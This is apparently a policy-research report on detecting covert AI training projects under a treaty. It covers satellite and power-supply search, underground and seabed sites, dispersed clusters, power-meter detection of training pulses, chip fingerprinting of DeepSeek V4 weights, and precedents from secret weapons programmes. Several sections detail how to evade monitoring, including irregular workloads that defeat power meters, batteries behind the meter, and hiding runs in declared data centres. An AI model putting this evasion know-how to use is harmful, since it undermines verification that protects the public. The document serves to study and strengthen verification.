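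Epoch AI's searches usually start from a tip. After its researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio by accident while looking for one of Meta's. The people running a covert project would not disclose its county, although a missing shipment of chips might narrow the search to a region.

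To search a whole country without a tip, a verifier would need software to sort the images. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a data-centre classifier in 2025 and tested it on sites whose locations and sizes he already knew. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every facility above 10 MW but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test therefore provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW.

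A perfect score on sites above 10 MW is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many such sites were tested. If a classifier recognised 30 sites out of 30, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in ten. The test also used data centres that nobody had tried to disguise.

False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose a country has 200,000 buildings large enough to be worth checking, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. Analysts would have 2,000 false alarms to rule out. At four a day, one analyst would need 500 working days, so a small team could finish in a few months. But a classifier sensitive enough to catch disguised sites might flag 10% of buildings, which would take 5,000 working days to check. The analysts would also be more likely to dismiss the right building, since its designers would have planned it to pass that kind of check.

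*Global Renewables Watch* (2025) is evidence that a worldwide search is possible for some kinds of site. Its researchers trained software to map commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines across the world and to date their construction back to October 2017. They needed a second model to filter out false positives, which they describe as labour-intensive. Their task was also easier than a verifier's would be, because volunteers had already labelled many solar farms and turbines on OpenStreetMap, each type looks much the same everywhere, and few owners try to hide them.

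### What Epoch AI's catalogue shows about search

Epoch AI runs the most thorough public search for AI data centres. Its catalogue launched in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts their capacity at about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, which is the source of the 15% figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use. By late November 2026, the catalogue contained 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of computing equipment. As of 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

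Neither percentage is a detection rate, because Epoch AI looks mainly for the largest sites, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Its researchers may never have tried to find a site that is missing from the catalogue. The threefold rise in a year shows how much more a small team can find with more time, at least when owners publish permits and press releases.

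The sites in the catalogue are also easier to find than a covert one would be. Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news stories, social media posts and existing databases, and it warns that data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing that it has not counted. The example project, at 130 MW, is only slightly above that level.

Secrecy about a site is weak evidence against its owner, because lawful developers are secretive too. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that developers often hide behind holding companies for as long as they can. Meta, for example, has used one called Wildcat LLC.

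Intelligence services can probably find more than public researchers do. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how outside analysts first revealed a new Chinese missile field using commercial images. The US government may already have known about it and kept quiet to protect its sources. Public results like Epoch AI's and Clymer's are therefore closer to a lower bound on a well-funded verifier's ability to detect an undisguised site.

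### How detection changes with the size of the site

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, is the only published attempt to work out how small a site can get before each detection method stops working. It compares sites of four sizes, with and without efforts by the owner to hide them. The table summarises its reasoning about physical detection.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | No concealment | Active concealment |
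|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large outdoor plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | A hidden site cannot be ruled out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Not feasible | Not feasible |

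Detection becomes much less likely below 10,000 H100-equivalents because smaller sites can use ordinary cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and can be cooled by the kind of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

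This argument is of limited help with the example project, because cooling towers are common on buildings that large. If floor space grows in line with the number of chips, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 20,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres, 43% have a cooling tower. An analyst would therefore have to notice that the building had more cooling than its supposed purpose required, and some factories need a lot.

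Koopmanschap and Barten say their 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, Clymer's. They say the analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but that a better search might find smaller ones. They also say active concealment has not been studied enough, so the right-hand column of the table is mostly informed opinion.

The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about search than Koopmanschap and Barten are, partly because its analyst was thinking of people looking through public images by eye, while Clymer tested software on images of places already known to contain data centres. Neither has tried searching a whole country for a disguised building, which is what a verifier would have to do. Until somebody does, the evidence supports high confidence that a good analyst would recognise an undisguised 130 MW site, but only moderate confidence that anybody would find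 a disguised one.

### What the power supply gives away

A site of this size usually gets its electricity from the grid. The owner applies for a connection, engineers check whether the network can carry the load, and the utility builds a substation and perhaps a new transmission line. Each step leaves records and involves people outside the project. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, so they know where each one goes. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records of specialised data-centre components to look for hidden sites, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes checking customs data for these components.

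A substation's size can indicate how much power it can supply, as it did at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image of the site, marking one substation that could supply 8 MW and the location of a future one that would supply 150 MW. When a third substation appeared, similar in size to the 150 MW one, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcements confirmed this.

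A project can avoid the grid by generating its own electricity, but that leaves other evidence. Gas turbines have tall exhaust stacks that analysts can count from above. Local officials offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines, and photographs from a chartered flight in spring 2025 showed 35. The people who paid for the flight already knew where the site was, so the case shows only that turbines are easy to count once the site is known.

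At 40% efficiency, diesel generators supplying 130 MW would need about 780,000 litres of fuel a day, enough to fill 26 tanker lorries of 30,000 litres each. A gas pipeline would avoid the need for lorries, but the pipeline operator would know how much gas the site was using. On-site generation is also becoming less suspicious, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power may make it normal.

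Utility records can help a verifier to find a site, because data centres use nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, while demand at most commercial buildings rises and falls. But many other businesses have steady demand too:

- Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. This is probably an undercount, because it misses some corporate and Chinese sites.
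- The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. This averages 75 MW each, and the largest can draw 500 MW.
- Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants run around the clock, as do large hospitals and university campuses.

A steady load of 10 MW therefore cannot show that a site is used for AI. Even at 130 MW, the example project could pass for a large cryptocurrency mine. But the records can still narrow a search of the whole country to a list of addresses. If a country had 500 customers with steady loads above 10 MW, inspectors could remove the declared data centres from the list and check the rest one by one. This would be much harder for 1 MW loads. Pilz and Heim's figures imply that there are between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres above that size, and supermarkets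 and cold stores would add many more sites.

A verifier can read a utility's records of electricity use only if the utility hands them over. The government running a covert project may own the utility and could order it to report the project's load as a smelter's. A treaty could require access to the original records, but inspectors would still have to check them for alterations by comparing them with fuel purchases, generation figures and readings at neighbouring substations. Without reliable records, the verifier would depend on images and informants.

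### One image or informant can reveal both

Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power monitoring as independent ways of finding a site. Power monitoring may reveal a building that looks ordinary but uses too much electricity, and satellite images may reveal a data centre that runs on its own generators. Treating the two as independent is reasonable when the power data comes from utility meters, because the verifier gets the images and the meter readings from different sources.

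But much of the evidence about power comes from images. Two of the three features that Epoch AI looks for from above, backup generators and a substation, are part of the power supply. A single image of Colossus from October 2025 shows the main building, three substations, 12 gas turbines, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. An analyst who never opened that image would miss its evidence of both the construction and the power supply.

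A single document can also reveal both the building and its power supply. American data centres need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications can include the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of buildings. An electrician who installs the transformers has usually seen the server halls too, and could describe both to a journalist or a foreign intelligence service.

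The same causes can hide both a site's construction and its power use. A convincing cover story explains both the new building and its large grid connection, and a government that keeps the permits secret will probably keep the utility records secret too. If a verifier overlooks a site during construction, six months of power evidence does not provide a fully independent chance to find it, so the estimates for the two stages cannot be combined as if they were independent.

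### Underground and underwater sites

The project could try to avoid satellite search by building underground. A mine or an excavated cavern would hide the server halls, and its owner could pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. Twenty thousand square metres of halls six metres high would still require digging out 120,000 cubic metres of solid rock, which would take up about 180,000 cubic metres once broken. Lorries carrying 15 cubic metres each would need 12,000 trips to remove it, or about 44 a day for nine months. This traffic would attract little attention at a working mine but might attract a lot at a military base. Using an existing cavern would avoid most of the digging.

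An underground site also needs electricity, fresh air, and a way to remove 130 MW of heat. If it used river water and warmed it by 10°C, it would need about three cubic metres of water a second, with large pipes and an intake. Cooling towers could be used instead, but they would have to stand on the surface. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from pumps and fans that satellites could not see. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the sensors have to be near the site, so they can help to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. They also warn that damping the vibrations might defeat the sensors.

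The seabed is a worse site. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents there. They estimate the cluster would draw 150–200 MW and need 75 to 100 sealed capsules of 2 MW each, spread over about two to nine hectares. Power and cooling look manageable, since existing undersea cables carry far more electricity than this and the sea is cold.

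Repairs would be much more difficult. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many of these problems need a technician to unplug a part or clean a connector. Microsoft's experimental capsule off the Orkney islands had only about an eighth as many server failures as a comparable site on land, but nobody could repair the failed servers until the capsule came up two years later. A state could install many spare chips and connections, but this would take a lot of money and time.

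Once the capsules were in place, a verifier would have trouble finding them. Optical and radar satellites cannot detect objects 30 metres down, and currents would usually disperse the heat before it noticeably warmed the surface. Underwater microphones could pick up the transformers' hum from roughly 5–20 km away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds. At that range, the microphones would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters.

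Construction would be far more visible at sea than on land. Teague and colleagues count about 60 cable-laying ships in the world, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cable the project would need. These ships carry tracking transponders, and satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and their submarine shipyards would be the most likely source of the capsules. Repair ships would keep returning to the same patch of sea. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to use an underground site or disguise a data centre as an ordinary industrial building.

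### Dispersed sites and declared data centres

Splitting the project among many small sites weakens satellite search more than any disguise does. If the project were split among twenty sites, each would use 6.5 MW, and Clymer's test had no examples in that size range. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use would reveal such a site, since it would draw only about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. They also think a state could easily hide the extra cooling. They argue that a government could afford to split the run even if that made it 30% more expensive.

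However, the verifier needs to find only one of the twenty sites to know that something is wrong. If it had an independent 2% chance of detecting each site, it would have a 33% chance of detecting at least one. The real figure would be lower, because the sites would probably share a design and a cover story, so a verifier fooled by one would often be fooled by the others. After finding one site, the verifier would still have to find the other nineteen to stop the run. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and chip tracking to remain useful against clusters too small for satellite images to help.

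A project could go further and keep every site below the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The example project would then need 6,250 sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the treaty draft, examines this loophole in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). It proposes also limiting memory to 1,280 GB per unregistered cluster. According to its simulations, this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model and require five times as many sites.

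Satellites would be useless against such a network. But MIRI estimates that it would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians to set up and maintain the equipment, and considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician would talk. Inspectors who found one site might also trace its network traffic to others. These are good reasons to think that extreme dispersal would fail, although technicians might not know what they were maintaining, since a state could tell them that the machines were for something else.

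The last option is to hide the project inside a declared data centre. Baker's list of hiding places includes secret rooms in declared data centres and undeclared chips among declared ones. The declared work would then explain the building, its substation and its cooling towers. Epoch AI says that data centres use only 60–80% of their power capacity on average, so an extra 130 MW at a declared 1 GW site could fit within the capacity that normally goes unused. Satellite search cannot detect this. Inspectors would have to compare the building with its plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, and measure what the machines are doing.

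### Ranges for the two stages

The estimates below are for detection rather than suspicion. They assume the verifier has good satellites, some informants and limited access to utility records, and may already know that some chips are missing.

Suppose first that the example project disguises its single site as a factory. The verifier has perhaps a 60% chance of listing the building as a suspect by month 18, because of its large cooling plant and grid connection. Some equipment will arrive late and some suspects will have good cover stories, so the analysts might correctly identify only half of the listed sites in time. The probability of detection at this stage is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. It would be about 15% with pessimistic values of 40% and 35%, and about 55% with optimistic values of 80% and 70%.

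Of every 100 projects that started construction, 70 are still hidden going into the power stage. Of these, 30 are on the list but unconfirmed, and 40 have attracted no attention. New transformers, turbines or fuel deliveries might reveal 45% of the first group, because analysts are already watching them, but only 20% of the second. That is about 21 or 22 of the 70, or roughly 30%. Using lower and higher values for each group, with the matching construction estimates, gives a range from 15% to 50%.

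Other versions of the project would have different chances:

| Type of site | Construction stage | Power stage |
|---|---|---|
| New data centre with no disguise | 60–85% | 50–80% |
| Disguised or converted factory | 15–55% | 15–50% |
| Underground site with its own generators | 10–40% | 10–40% |
| Twenty sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents | 10–30% | 5–25% |

Clymer's results support the high figures in the first row, but the figures in the other rows depend heavily on judgement because nobody has published a test against disguised sites. A government could run a fair test by letting a company build a data centre under a false description and timing how long a separate team took to find it. The row for underground sites is especially uncertain, since a state with a suitable mine could hide a site much better than one that had to start digging.

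A tip about the region would raise the estimates considerably, because analysts could then check every large building there instead of relying on software to search the whole country. For a site on the grid, verified utility records would raise them almost as much. If the project converted a smelter that already had its own power lines, both estimates would fall towards the bottom of their ranges. Conversion would also take less time than building on empty land, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports now takes under two years even for the largest sites. xAI converted its factory in Memphis in 122 days. At that speed, the verifier might get only one or two sharp images before the chips were running.

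## Detecting the training run and the use of the model

The example project switches on its full cluster in month 24 and trains its model for three months. By the estimates for construction and power supply, about half of the projects that break ground would still be hidden in month 24. If the project has a secret site, the verifier still has to notice it from outside. When the run is hidden inside a declared data centre, the verifier may already have a meter on the power cable and only has to tell forbidden training from permitted work. There is much better evidence that verifiers can succeed in the metered case.

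### What a working site gives away

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer becomes heat, so the site gives off about 130 MW day and night. That is 6.5 kW per square metre for a building of 20,000 square metres, more than six times the intensity of strong sunlight. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect hot machinery, which would show that the site is running. But thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have pixels 100 metres wide, which can blur a row of cooling towers into its surroundings. Cooling towers also lose most of their heat by evaporating water, so their surfaces stay fairly cool. Removing all the heat by evaporation would take about 4.7 million litres of water a day, and the vapour would form a visible plume in cold weather.

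A mismatch between a site's electricity use and its cover story is a better clue to what the machines are for than heat, because factories get hot too. A real aluminium smelter drawing 130 MW would produce roughly 220 tonnes of metal a day and use about twice that weight of alumina, which together would fill at least 25 lorries a day. A data centre posing as a smelter would have almost no such traffic. This clue doesn't help if the site poses as a cryptocurrency mine, because a real mine uses electricity and ships nothing.

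Training also makes the power draw pulse, because all the chips compute for a fraction of a second and then draw less power while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with power dropping by about 30% during the exchange. At the example site the swing would be 30 to 40 MW. Instruments elsewhere on the grid might register a swing that large and lead the verifier to a site it did not know about. However, operators have ordinary reasons to smooth these swings, since they can disturb the grid.

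Network traffic reveals little about a project at a single site, because the heavy traffic stays inside the building. The training data can arrive by courier. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, according to Quartz (2026). At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 130 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. A project split among twenty sites would have to keep exchanging data between them throughout the run.

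Maintenance is hard to avoid. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, the example cluster would have about 47 interruptions a day and more than 4,000 over the run. Restarting the software would fix some of them, but the site would still need technicians around the clock. The spare parts would probably attract little attention, since a van can carry a day's supply. The technicians are a bigger risk because they may tell others about the project.

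These traces add only a little to the verifier's chances of catching a project. Of every 100 projects that began construction, about 49 would still be hidden when training started: 17 at sites on the verifier's list of suspects and 32 at sites nobody had noticed. If three months of operation exposed 25% of the suspects and 5% of the others, the verifier would detect about six of the 49, or 12%. With rates of 10% and 2%, it would detect about 5% of the 49, and with rates of 45% and 12%, nearly 25%. All the inputs to these estimates are judgements.

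### Training behind a meter

Suppose a treaty allows large data centres to run finished models to answer requests (inference) but not to train new ones. A state could declare a data centre for inference and secretly train on it. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check on known chips, including security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and interviews with staff. They warn that nobody has yet built or tested much of the technology. Power meters are among the simpler options, because the verifier can clamp one onto an input cable without trusting the operator's chips or software.

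Kimpson and colleagues tested whether such a meter could reveal training by its regular pulse. Inference has no steady pulse in their model, because requests constantly join and leave the queue. The frequency of a real training run's pulse drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so they borrowed a technique called Viterbi tracking from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their software cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies while changing little from one frame to the next. Training produces a path with a higher score than inference, where the best path only connects bits of noise.

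The alarm threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of five-minute windows from a data centre that mainly ran inference. At that setting, the tracker detected at least 96% of simulated windows in which the operator trained without trying to hide it. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency did almost as well when the pulse was steady, detecting 98% of windows, but it detected only 23% when the pulse's frequency wandered moderately.

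The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. A utility meter that records electricity use every 15 minutes for billing would miss the pulse, so the verifier would need to install its own meter.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of disguising the run, at 46 settings in all. The tracker still detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of those settings. Only making the work very irregular substantially reduced detection, and the most effective version of this, which they tested separately, hid 73% of windows.

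That version needed 93% more computing to train a 30-million-parameter language model equally well in a small experiment, or 81% more after the training settings were retuned. If the 93% penalty applied to the example project, its run would take 174 days instead of 90, giving the verifier almost three extra months. It might not apply, because frontier models are thousands of times larger. But Gargiulo and Kulp, whose results Kimpson and colleagues cite, also measured a penalty on real hardware. They tried four other ways of evading a power probe on a single Nvidia H200, which reduced its output by 28–69%.

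### From five minutes to a whole day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so the tracker would almost certainly flag at least one even if an operator hid 73% of them. But the verifier can't accuse a site every time a window is flagged, because innocent sites get flagged too. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an innocent data centre would have about three windows flagged a day, and about 19 innocent sites out of 20 would have at least one. A verifier metering 500 data centres would get more than 1,400 false alarms every day.

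Kimpson and colleagues solve this with a sequential test, which adds up evidence as it arrives and can stop at any moment. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 windows from simulated data centres with no hidden run. The share of those windows that score at least as high is called *p*, and they convert it into a measure of evidence:

e = 1 / (2√p).

If only 1% of innocent windows score as high as a given window, that window has an *e* of 5. An average window, with a *p* of 0.5, has an *e* of about 0.7. The test multiplies these *e* values together, so suspicious windows raise the product and ordinary ones lower it. It raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two windows with the highest possible score would be enough, since each has an *e* of about 35.

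The test limits the risk of a false alarm even if the verifier watches a site for months, provided the innocent windows are independent. If there is no hidden training, *e* averages 1, so multiplying the values is like starting with £1 and staking the whole sum on one fair bet after another. A gambler who does this has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching £1,000, however many bets they make. When Kimpson and colleagues ran the test on 2,000 simulated innocent days, it raised three false alarms.

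They also ran it on 200 simulated days of training with the most effective disguise. The table compares the results with 1 − 0.73ⁿ, the chance of at least one flagged window in *n* windows if each had an independent 27% chance of detection.

| Time watched | Windows | Runs that the test caught | Chance of at least one flagged window if all were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | 44% | 97.7% |
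| 6 hours | 72 | 75% | All but about 1 in 7 billion |
| 24 hours | 288 | 87% | All but about 1 in 10³⁹ |

The comparison is slightly unfair because the sequential test requires more than one flagged window. But suppose the verifier waited for ten flagged windows in a day, a number that fewer than 1 in 1,000 innocent sites would reach. If windows were independent, a training run would produce about 78 in a day, so the verifier would still catch practically every run.

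The gap arises because the 27% detection rate is an average and some runs are consistently much harder to detect than others. Each simulated run kept the same basic rhythm and background load all day, so a run that was hard to detect in the morning was still hard to detect at night. In the runs with the least favourable rhythms, the tracker flagged only 1–7% of windows. In 15 of the 200 runs, it flagged 2% or fewer, or about six windows a day at most, compared with three at an innocent site. In 25 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would never raise an alarm however long the verifier watched.

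If the windows had been independent, six or seven would have given an 87% chance of at least one detection. A day of watching therefore provided only about as much evidence as half an hour of independent windows. The same lack of independence is a problem when combining the chances of detection at different stages.

A different form of irregular work hid 55% of windows, but the test still caught 68% of those runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. This form of irregular work also needed 267% more computing in the small experiment.

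The 87% figure could be too high or too low for a real run. Kimpson and colleagues chose each run's rhythm at random, while an operator who knew the detector well could choose one that it detects poorly. But a run lasting three months or more would probably not keep the same rhythm throughout, since engineers change settings and restart after failures. Some of these changes would make the run easier to detect.

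### How far to trust the simulation

All the power recordings in the study were synthetic. The model of training power is based on published measurements of data centres and chips, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. If real inference pulses more than they assumed, a threshold based on their model would produce more false alarms. The best way to check would be to measure a real cluster of chips with an external meter, which they plan to do.

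The results also assume that the verifier owns the meter, chooses its specifications and can tell if anyone tampers with it. The state would still control everything behind the meter. Energy storage between the chips and the meter could flatten the pulse, and a data centre might have such storage for innocent reasons. The verifier could respond by putting a second meter closer to the chips, if the treaty allowed it. The study does not cover training methods in which the chips don't all work in step.

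An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone is training. Kimpson and colleagues tried five other loads with a regular cycle, including a power controller and inference requests that arrived in waves, and their classifiers labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time. The verifier would have to ask the operator what was running and check the answer.

This becomes harder if the treaty allows some training, because the verifier then needs to know how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that power readings are poor evidence of this, since the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computation. In their worst case, based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, a power reading could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. When they also let the verifier rerun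 the declared work and restricted the operator in other ways, the amount of work that could be hidden fell to 5.9% of capacity. At a declared 1 GW site with the same kind of chips as the example project, 5.9% would be roughly 45,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than half of the example project's cluster, but it could still exceed the treaty draft's training limit in less than a day.

For a large run at a site declared only for inference, a trusted meter might give the verifier a 60–90% chance of detection within a few days. The top of this range is close to the simulated result against the best disguise, and the lower figures allow for batteries, innocent pulses and unexpected conditions at real sites. If the operator didn't try to hide the run, the chance would probably be above 90%. These estimates don't apply to the example project's disguised factory, where the verifier has no meter.

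### Signs of a finished model in use

The project finishes training in month 27, and how visible it is after that depends largely on how it uses the model. A single copy of a large model can run on a rack of servers or less, so a few hundred government researchers could use it without a noticeable rise in electricity use. If the state wanted thousands of copies to work on weapons research or cyber operations, it would probably keep the original cluster busy. The site would then continue to produce heat and draw power, but without the regular power fluctuations of training.

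Using the model may also reveal abilities that the state shouldn't have. Suppose the treaty limits the state to models trained on 10²⁴ operations, but it suddenly finds software flaws at a rate that other countries have managed only with models trained on 3×10²⁶. The verifier would have good reason to be suspicious. Better algorithms could explain some of the gap, but if they cut the computing needed to a third each year, as one estimate suggests, they would take more than five years to make up a factor of 300.

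Outsiders who see a state using an AI model still might not conclude that it ran a covert project, because it could have stolen the model or used another developer's model to help train its own, a technique called distillation. Military use is particularly hard to interpret, because outsiders may see only that an operation went well. A commercial service gives them much more to study, since any customer can test it. If the state publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can examine them.

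For the example project, which keeps its model secret, a reasonable estimate is a 25% chance of detection in the first year of use, with a range from 10% to 50%. If each three-month period carried an independent 12% chance of detection, the chance over a year would be 40%. But a site that has stayed hidden for 27 months is probably hard to find, so continued watching would have less than a 40% chance of detecting it. Suspicious abilities would raise the chance of detection, but only enough to make up part of the difference.

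### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's V4 models show how evidence can emerge before and after a release. On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which US rules barred from export to China. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official believed the chips were probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used them. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026) adds that the official expected DeepSeek to claim it had used chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

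DeepSeek did not respond to the allegation. It released a preview of V4 two months later, on 24 April. *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (Baptista, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports that the company had acknowledged using Nvidia chips but had not said whether those chips were subject to export bans. Huawei said its chips had done some of the training, and Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek said the same.

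Outsiders disagreed about what had happened. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) concluded that DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia chips, but described the company as limited to Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell.

Technical evidence came on 12 November, more than six months after the release. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Unemployment Labs examined the published weights. Developers start training from random numbers, and the pattern of those numbers depends partly on the type of chip that generates them. Traces of the pattern survive training. Unemployment Labs searched trillions of combinations of starting conditions and chip layouts for ones that reproduced these traces. Both V4 models matched Blackwell chips, while the older DeepSeek-V3 matched Hopper.

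The match is strong evidence about the chips, because the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the matches for the suspect models were far too close to be due to chance. However, the method only identifies the chips that created the starting numbers, and the developer could in principle have trained the model on other chips. It also can't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them, so the claim about Inner Mongolia still rests on the official's word.

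The official's allegation came too late to stop the training, since the model was almost ready for release. The Information's December 2025 report that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips for its next model might have come in time. The Decoder described Blackwell chips as reportedly essential to that model. Unemployment Labs estimates that the larger V4 model took two to three months to train. If the run ended shortly before the official spoke, it began around the time of the December report. But ChinaTalk relays a Chinese press report of a serious training failure in mid-2025, so the successful run could have happened at almost any time in the second half of that year. The US government may also have known long before it said anything in public.

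Unemployment Labs estimates that the larger run used about 2,000–2,500 Blackwell chips. That is roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of the example project, and a cluster that small is hard to find by satellite. If the official was right about the location, intelligence services can sometimes find clusters of that size by other means. But DeepSeek was a well-known company preparing a public release, so American officials had good reason to watch it. A secret state laboratory would attract less attention and would not publish its weights.

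In July, the US government made a similar allegation against another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. It said Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented computing time abroad to train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Moonshot released Kimi K3 that same month, and Unemployment Labs later found the Blackwell pattern in the model's weights.

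### Why late detection can still deter

A smaller penalty can deter a state if its project might still be exposed after training. Suppose a government thinks it has a 50% chance of finishing a model it values at V, and that exposure at any time would bring a penalty of L. If the verifier could detect projects only while they could still be stopped, the government would expect to gain 0.5V − 0.5L, so a penalty larger than V would deter it. If the verifier could also expose another 30% of projects after training, the expected gain would fall to 0.5V − 0.8L, and a penalty of about 0.63V would be enough. This reasoning fails if the finished model makes the state so powerful that nobody can punish it.

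The extra computing needed to hide a training run adds to the deterrent. A government that needed nearly twice as much computing to get past a power meter might decide the model was not worth it, even if it expected to avoid detection.

Late detection can also lead a government to restrict the next project. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing to companies based in China. It also tightens controls on exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Although the rule was not a direct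 answer to the DeepSeek findings, it shows what a government can still do after a model is finished. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the tighter restrictions are reducing Chinese access to chips in the short term.

But exposure deters only if a penalty follows. Unemployment Labs found that Ant Group, another Chinese company, released a model in August 2026 that matched Hopper chips and one in October that matched Blackwell. If the newer run took two to three months, it began well after the public accusation against DeepSeek. Ant Group may have had lawful access to the Blackwell chips, for example by renting them abroad, but the accusation evidently did not deter it from using them.

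## How long past secret programmes stayed hidden

Many of the stage estimates so far depend on judgement, because no verifier has had to find a hidden cluster as big as the example project's. The nearest precedents are secret weapons programmes, in which states also obtained specialised equipment, built sites and kept a large staff quiet while foreign intelligence services looked for evidence. These programmes give a rough idea of how long a determined state can hide a large project, and so of whether the stage estimates are plausible.

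### Eight programmes and how they came to light

Most of the programmes in the table involved uranium enrichment, which concentrates the form of uranium that a bomb needs. "Years hidden" is the time from a programme's start until outsiders were confident of what they had found or the state revealed the programme. The dates are rounded.

| Programme | Start | First suspicion | Confirmation | Years hidden | Stage reached when found | What exposed it |
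|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | By 1979 | 1992 | 16 | Large-scale production | A defector in 1989 |
| South Africa's bomb | 1974 | By 1977 | 1993 | 3 | Test site dug, no usable bomb | Satellite images in 1977 |
| Iraq's enrichment effort | 1981 | 1980s | 1991 | 10 | First small batches of enriched uranium | Inspectors after a lost war |
| Libya's enrichment effort | 1997 | 2000 | 2003 | 6 | Centrifuge parts, no working plant | An agent among its suppliers, then a seized shipment |
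| Syria's al-Kibar reactor | 2001 | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Almost ready to run | Photographs from inside |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | 2001 | By 2002 | 2003 | 1.5 | Under construction | A dissident group, and probably US intelligence |
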